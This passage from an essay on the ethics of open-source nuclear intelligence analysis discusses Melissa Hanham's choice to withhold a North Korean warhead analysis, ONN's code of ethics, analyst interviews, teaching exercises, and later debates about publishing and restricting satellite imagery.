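Later editions only partly address the complaint. In 2025 the U.S. State Department gave several facts about North Korea that outsiders could check. It cited the IAEA's observation that the reactor at Yongbyon had stopped between mid-August and mid-October 2024, long enough to refuel it. It also cited state media photographs of Kim Jong Un at a uranium enrichment plant, and signs of continued mining and milling near Pyongsan, one of the sites Hanham's team had studied. For Iran, it gave the IAEA's estimate of 182.3 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent.

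Most of this evidence came from the IAEA or North Korea itself, so the department could publish it without exposing its own sources. The evidence is also not clearly an improvement, since the 2020 edition already had seven pages on Iran's nuclear activities. The federation's complaint was strongest on nuclear testing, and the department again expressed concern about Russia and China on this subject in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association. The section on promises not to test is only one page long in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, which leaves little room for evidence.

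Public evidence about North Korea also became harder to get in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions and had investigated the Chinese missile trucks. In response, the United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team, which can publish its findings on sanctions violations. Unlike the UN panel, it does not include Russia or China.

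## When should an analyst hold back what she has found?

Hanham once withheld an analysis because she feared that publishing it could do harm. By her account, North Korea released photographs in 2017 of a round silver object that it presented as a nuclear warhead. She wanted to know whether the object was credible, and whether North Korea now had a device small and light enough for several of its missiles. She estimated its size from what else was in the pictures, including Kim Jong Un, and examined its surface closely. She chose not to publish her measurements or her comparison with images of other warheads.

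Hanham explained the decision in *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (2020), an essay she wrote with Jaewoo Shin, an analyst at ONN. She worried that her analysis could help someone design a weapon, and that it could lend credibility to a propaganda campaign that threatened the region. She weighed these harms against the public's interest in understanding nuclear weapons well enough to make good decisions about them. She and Shin wrote that they were still grappling with the case.

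Publishing either answer about the warhead could have caused trouble. A finding that it looked credible would have strengthened North Korea's threats, while a finding that it looked flawed would have weakened the propaganda but might have shown the designers what to fix. *Feeling the Burden* (2021), from the Stanley Center, an American organisation whose work includes nuclear risk, quotes an anonymous analyst who had the same fear about pointing out faults in North Korean missiles. But the photographs were already public, and a government with its own weapons experts could have done the same analysis, so Hanham's silence mattered more for people without such experts.

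Hanham had shared her results more freely in 2015, when she published her estimate of a submarine missile's size and explained how she had reached it. A missile's length is probably much less useful to a weapons designer than a close study of a warhead, but her views had also changed. In her 2022 guide for people who teach analysts, she counted herself among those who had at first concentrated on technical breakthroughs and neglected ethics.

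### The Boulder workshop

In July 2019 ONN and the Stanley Center brought together analysts, journalists and people from satellite companies in Boulder, Colorado. Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics helped run the discussions. Most participants said they regularly thought about the ethics of their work. But when the organisers asked them to rate the resources they had for making ethical decisions, they overwhelmingly answered that they knew of none. Hanham and Shin also noticed that North Americans and Europeans dominated the field, so people from the countries under study often had little say in what analysts published about those countries.

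The Stanley Center's report on the workshop, *The Gray Spectrum* (January 2020), described one participant's dilemma. Two days after the tsunami of March 2011, an analyst obtained a satellite image of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. She could see that the danger to residents was far greater than the government's evacuation zone implied, and she thought she might be the only person with the image. Publishing it could have helped people protect themselves from radiation, but also added to the chaos and hindered rescue workers. She had four hours to decide. She sent the information privately to contacts in several governments and non-governmental organisations, which could help residents only if those contacts acted on it.

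The workshop mainly recommended education, a code of ethics and peer support. Participants wanted published case studies, model courses and training for analysts and the journalists who quote them. They suggested that a diverse, international group draft the code. They also proposed a network whose members would review each other's work before publication, and an ombudsman to investigate complaints. Funders could favour applicants with trained analysts, which would give employers a reason to pay for the training.

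Some participants feared that a code would be little more than branding, and the Stanley Center acknowledged little evidence that codes improve behaviour. It still favoured one, partly because drafting a code makes people discuss their values. It also wanted training and enforcement alongside the code.

### ONN's code of ethics

Open Nuclear Network (ONN) published its own *Code Of Ethics* on 25 June 2020. Staff could collect only open-source information and had to respect people's reasonable expectations of privacy. They were not to put speed ahead of accuracy, and before publishing they had to consider whether their work could help escalate a conflict. Under the code, legal access to information did not in itself justify publishing it, a principle Hanham and Shin repeated in their essay.

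Colleagues had to review each analysis before publication. Where appropriate, they would form a "red team" to look for weaknesses in the argument. Analysts faced no penalty for being wrong in these internal discussions, which should have made it easier to raise a doubt or try out an unusual explanation. If ONN published a mistake, it had to correct it promptly and prominently. The Director, Laura Rockwood, rather than Hanham, had the final say in an ethical dilemma.

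Some of these commitments could conflict. ONN promised to explain its ethical choices to its audience and to publish the materials others need to repeat its quantitative research. But explaining in detail why a warhead measurement was withheld might reveal part of what an organisation wanted to protect. The code had no rule for settling such conflicts, and ONN described it as a guide rather than a set of rules.

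Hanham and Shin argued that explicit ethical standards could make analysis more accurate and credible, contrary to the common view that ethics holds research back. Independent groups depend on their credibility, and a group that can show how it handles dilemmas gives outsiders a reason to trust it. Review and red teaming also help colleagues catch errors. On a podcast from the defence intelligence company Janes, Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart similarly said that analysts have an ethical duty to admit uncertainty and consider other explanations, so ethics has to be part of the work from the beginning.

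The claim about accuracy is plausible, but it mainly supports peer review, which an organisation can adopt without a code of ethics. Hanham and Shin gave no figures showing that ONN made fewer mistakes as a result, and ONN was still setting up its review process when they wrote.

Accuracy can't replace an ethical decision either. For *Feeling the Burden*, the Stanley Center interviewed 20 analysts and eight journalists in June and July 2020. When asked about ethics, some described how carefully they checked their facts. In the warhead case, careful checking would have made the problem worse, because a more accurate measurement would have been more useful to a weapon designer.

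### What 25 analysts told her

Hanham interviewed 25 analysts by video in March and April 2021 for the workbook *Setting Your Moral Compass*. Nineteen said they had faced an ethical dilemma in their research, two said they never had, and four were not sure. Hanham reported that privacy was the analysts' greatest concern.

When the analysts faced a dilemma, 64 per cent consulted a peer in their own work group, 52 per cent a supervisor or leader, and 44 per cent someone outside the group. The main reason for not consulting anyone was that the subject was too sensitive. Only five analysts had official written guidance from their workplace. They most often asked for more guidance, followed by voluntary codes of conduct, but fewer than a third were interested in joining a body that would accredit them.

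The sample is so small that one person's answer moves each percentage by four points. The interviewees had also agreed to talk about ethics, so they may have been more likely than other analysts to recognise a dilemma. The interviews are good evidence that such dilemmas occur and that some analysts lack written guidance, but they can't show how common either problem is across the field.

### A missile image in a crisis

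Hanham turned the analysts' concerns into exercises. One continues the story of the two students who notice dark objects on a North Korean airstrip. North Korea has tested two intercontinental missiles in the previous month, the American president has threatened "fire and fury", and leaks suggest that he is ready to strike first. Jungho, who found the objects, thinks North Korea may be preparing another launch, but the objects could also be containers left out before construction work. He has only one image, which leaves their length uncertain by up to 1.4 metres, and even an exact measurement would not show what they were for. The site is next to a working civilian airport. Jungho also expects other groups to report the same activity within hours.

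The workbook takes the students through five steps adapted from the Markkula Center:

1. They identify the dilemma. The public may deserve to know about a launch, but a report could cause panic or help people who want a war.
2. They gather the facts, including who could suffer and who could advise them. Jungho's fellow student, Olivia, wants to ask their professor.
3. They weigh their options using six ethical approaches.
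4. They test their decision on a colleague, or imagine announcing it on television.
5. They act, and later compare the result with what they expected.

The table shows how the six approaches might apply to the image. The utilitarian and justice arguments are Hanham's own, and the others are illustrations.

| Approach | What the students consider | A possible argument |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Which choice does the most good and least harm | The risk of war outweighs the benefit of informing the public |
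| Rights | Which choice best respects everyone's rights | People who may be in danger have a right to know |
| Justice | Which choice treats people equally or fairly | Publishing gives everyone the same information |
| Common good | Which choice serves the whole community | A careful report could prevent rumours from spreading |
| Virtue | What sort of person they want to be | Wanting to be first is a poor reason to publish |
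| Care | Which choice protects relationships and addresses the causes of the dilemma | A private warning may do less to inflame the crisis |

Hanham wrote that the students could reach opposite conclusions from these approaches and both be right. The method helps them notice considerations they might have missed, but it doesn't determine which should count most.

It also gives them more choices than publishing or staying silent. They could wait for another image, although it might arrive after the launch. They could publish only part of what they know, work with an experienced journalist, or share the image with a few people. If they publish, Hanham's guide for teachers advises them to state the uncertainty in plain language and to write so that even an extremist could not misuse their analysis. She also warned that most people read only the headline and first paragraph, so the students should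 put their doubts there.

Hanham based the exercise on a real event. On 29 August 2017 North Korea launched a missile from Pyongyang's international airport, and it flew over the Japanese island of Hokkaido. The real analyst had decided not to publish, but someone else did shortly afterwards. When Hanham asked, the analyst stood by the decision. The launch shows that a warning would have been justified, but people in Japan could not have worked out from a picture of objects on an airstrip when or where a missile would fly.

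Another of the workbook's cases shows why an analyst might delay publication even when the records are accurate. Researchers were investigating a ship suspected of carrying fuel from North Korea in breach of sanctions. The legal owner appeared to be a 72-year-old Cambodian man who lived in a one-room house. The real analysts behind the case asked a large news organisation for help, and its local reporter spoke to the man. He said he did not know that anyone had bought a ship in his name. The news organisation published the ownership documents with his account.

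Hanham also included a case in which holding back might have been the worse choice. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, bought leaked Russian phone and travel records to identify the agents who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned in 2020. Eliot Higgins, who led Bellingcat, told Hanham that it might have been unethical not to use the data, because it could help prevent future assassinations.

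### Freelancers, rivals and official requests

Several freelancers told Hanham that any regulation would be hardest on people who work alone or in small organisations. At the Boulder workshop, participants had suggested an association funded by dues from organisations and free for individuals. Hanham also recommended informal help, such as asking a colleague or another group to look for weaknesses in a draft. These ideas would reduce the expense but not the time required, and a freelancer who waits for a review may find that someone else has published the story first.

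Many of Hanham's interviewees worried that others would ignore any guidance. Ashdown agreed that nobody can enforce standards on public analysts who have not accepted them, and thought that trying to impose them would raise problems of free expression. He expected several communities to develop, each with its own public standards. Readers could then see which standards an analyst had accepted. But he also pointed out that an early, sensational report usually gets more attention than a careful later one, so good conduct may bring little reward.

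The objection that rivals will publish anyway is harder to answer. Some of the Stanley Center's interviewees felt a duty to keep up, because a less expert analyst might otherwise break the story with flawed information. This argument is good when many groups are watching the same site, as in the missile case. It is weaker for the warhead, because Hanham's analysis took unusual skill and no launch was about to supersede it. An analyst can also prepare a careful account and hold it until somebody else publishes.

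Officials may ask an analyst to stay silent, but they are not always right to do so. One interviewee told the Stanley Center about finding an apparent expansion of Iran's nuclear activities. Official contacts clearly wanted the analyst to wait, probably because of negotiations, but the analyst published anyway and inspectors still got access to the site. Another interviewee accidentally discovered an American and allied military operation in Africa and readily agreed not to reveal it. The Stanley Center altered some of its stories to protect people's identities, so they are more useful as examples than as evidence of how often such requests are justified.

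### What later work has adopted and disputed

Researchers at ONN and the Stanley Center continued the work after Hanham left ONN. In *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (2022), Laderman, Xu and colleagues proposed a code for both non-governmental groups and the organisations that verify treaties. They submitted it to a symposium held by the IAEA, whose inspectors also use public information.

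Others have questioned whether analysts know enough about the harms they are supposed to weigh. *Deploying OSINT in armed conflict settings* (2023), an article on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, argued that poor understanding of new kinds of harm was making OSINT in war difficult to regulate. Hanham's six approaches can't make up for this lack of understanding, because an analyst has to predict the effects of publishing before she can weigh them.

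Koenig (2024), in *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, proposed a shorter method. An investigator first checks the law, then any code that applies to her profession. If neither settles the matter, she weighs her options against safety, accuracy and dignity. Koenig told investigators to prioritise the safety of everyone affected, which gives them clearer direction than six unranked approaches. Prioritising safety would favour Hanham's decision on the warhead, but it would not settle the missile case, where both publishing and silence could put people at risk. Koenig also warned that openness about methods can be dangerous. Publishing the exact place where someone filmed a video lets readers check the investigators' work, but it can also help someone find and punish the person who filmed it.

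*The Economics and Game Theory of OSINT Frontline Photography* (2025) treats open-source work in war as both a public good and a competitive product, which fits what analysts had told the Stanley Center about the pressure to be first. The OSINT manual from the non-profit Rise to Peace (2026) covers ethical limits and harm reduction alongside techniques for checking sources. Hanham had argued for teaching ethics and technical skills together, but by 2026 the idea was common enough that the manual may not have drawn on her work.

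During the 2026 war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs held back images before analysts could decide whether to publish what they showed. It delayed the release of images of all of Iran and of American and allied bases by two weeks, according to *Responding to OSINT*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The company said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack troops or civilians. The US government later asked it to withhold images of certain areas, and the company began approving releases case by case.

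Such a restriction partly deals with the problem of rivals, because nobody can publish an image that the company has not released. But it blocks harmless and valuable uses too. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, noted that the same image could support a human rights report or help an army choose a target. It warned that government restrictions could undermine journalism and the documentation of war crimes.

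An image may not stay private for long even if several companies refuse to sell it. In another of Hanham's cases, a consultant tries to buy pictures of a secret nuclear site in a country friendly to the United States. Several companies refuse before he finds recent images from a Chinese supplier. The real analyst on whom the case is based did not share the image but helped with a small article about the site. Another institution noticed the article and published the image.
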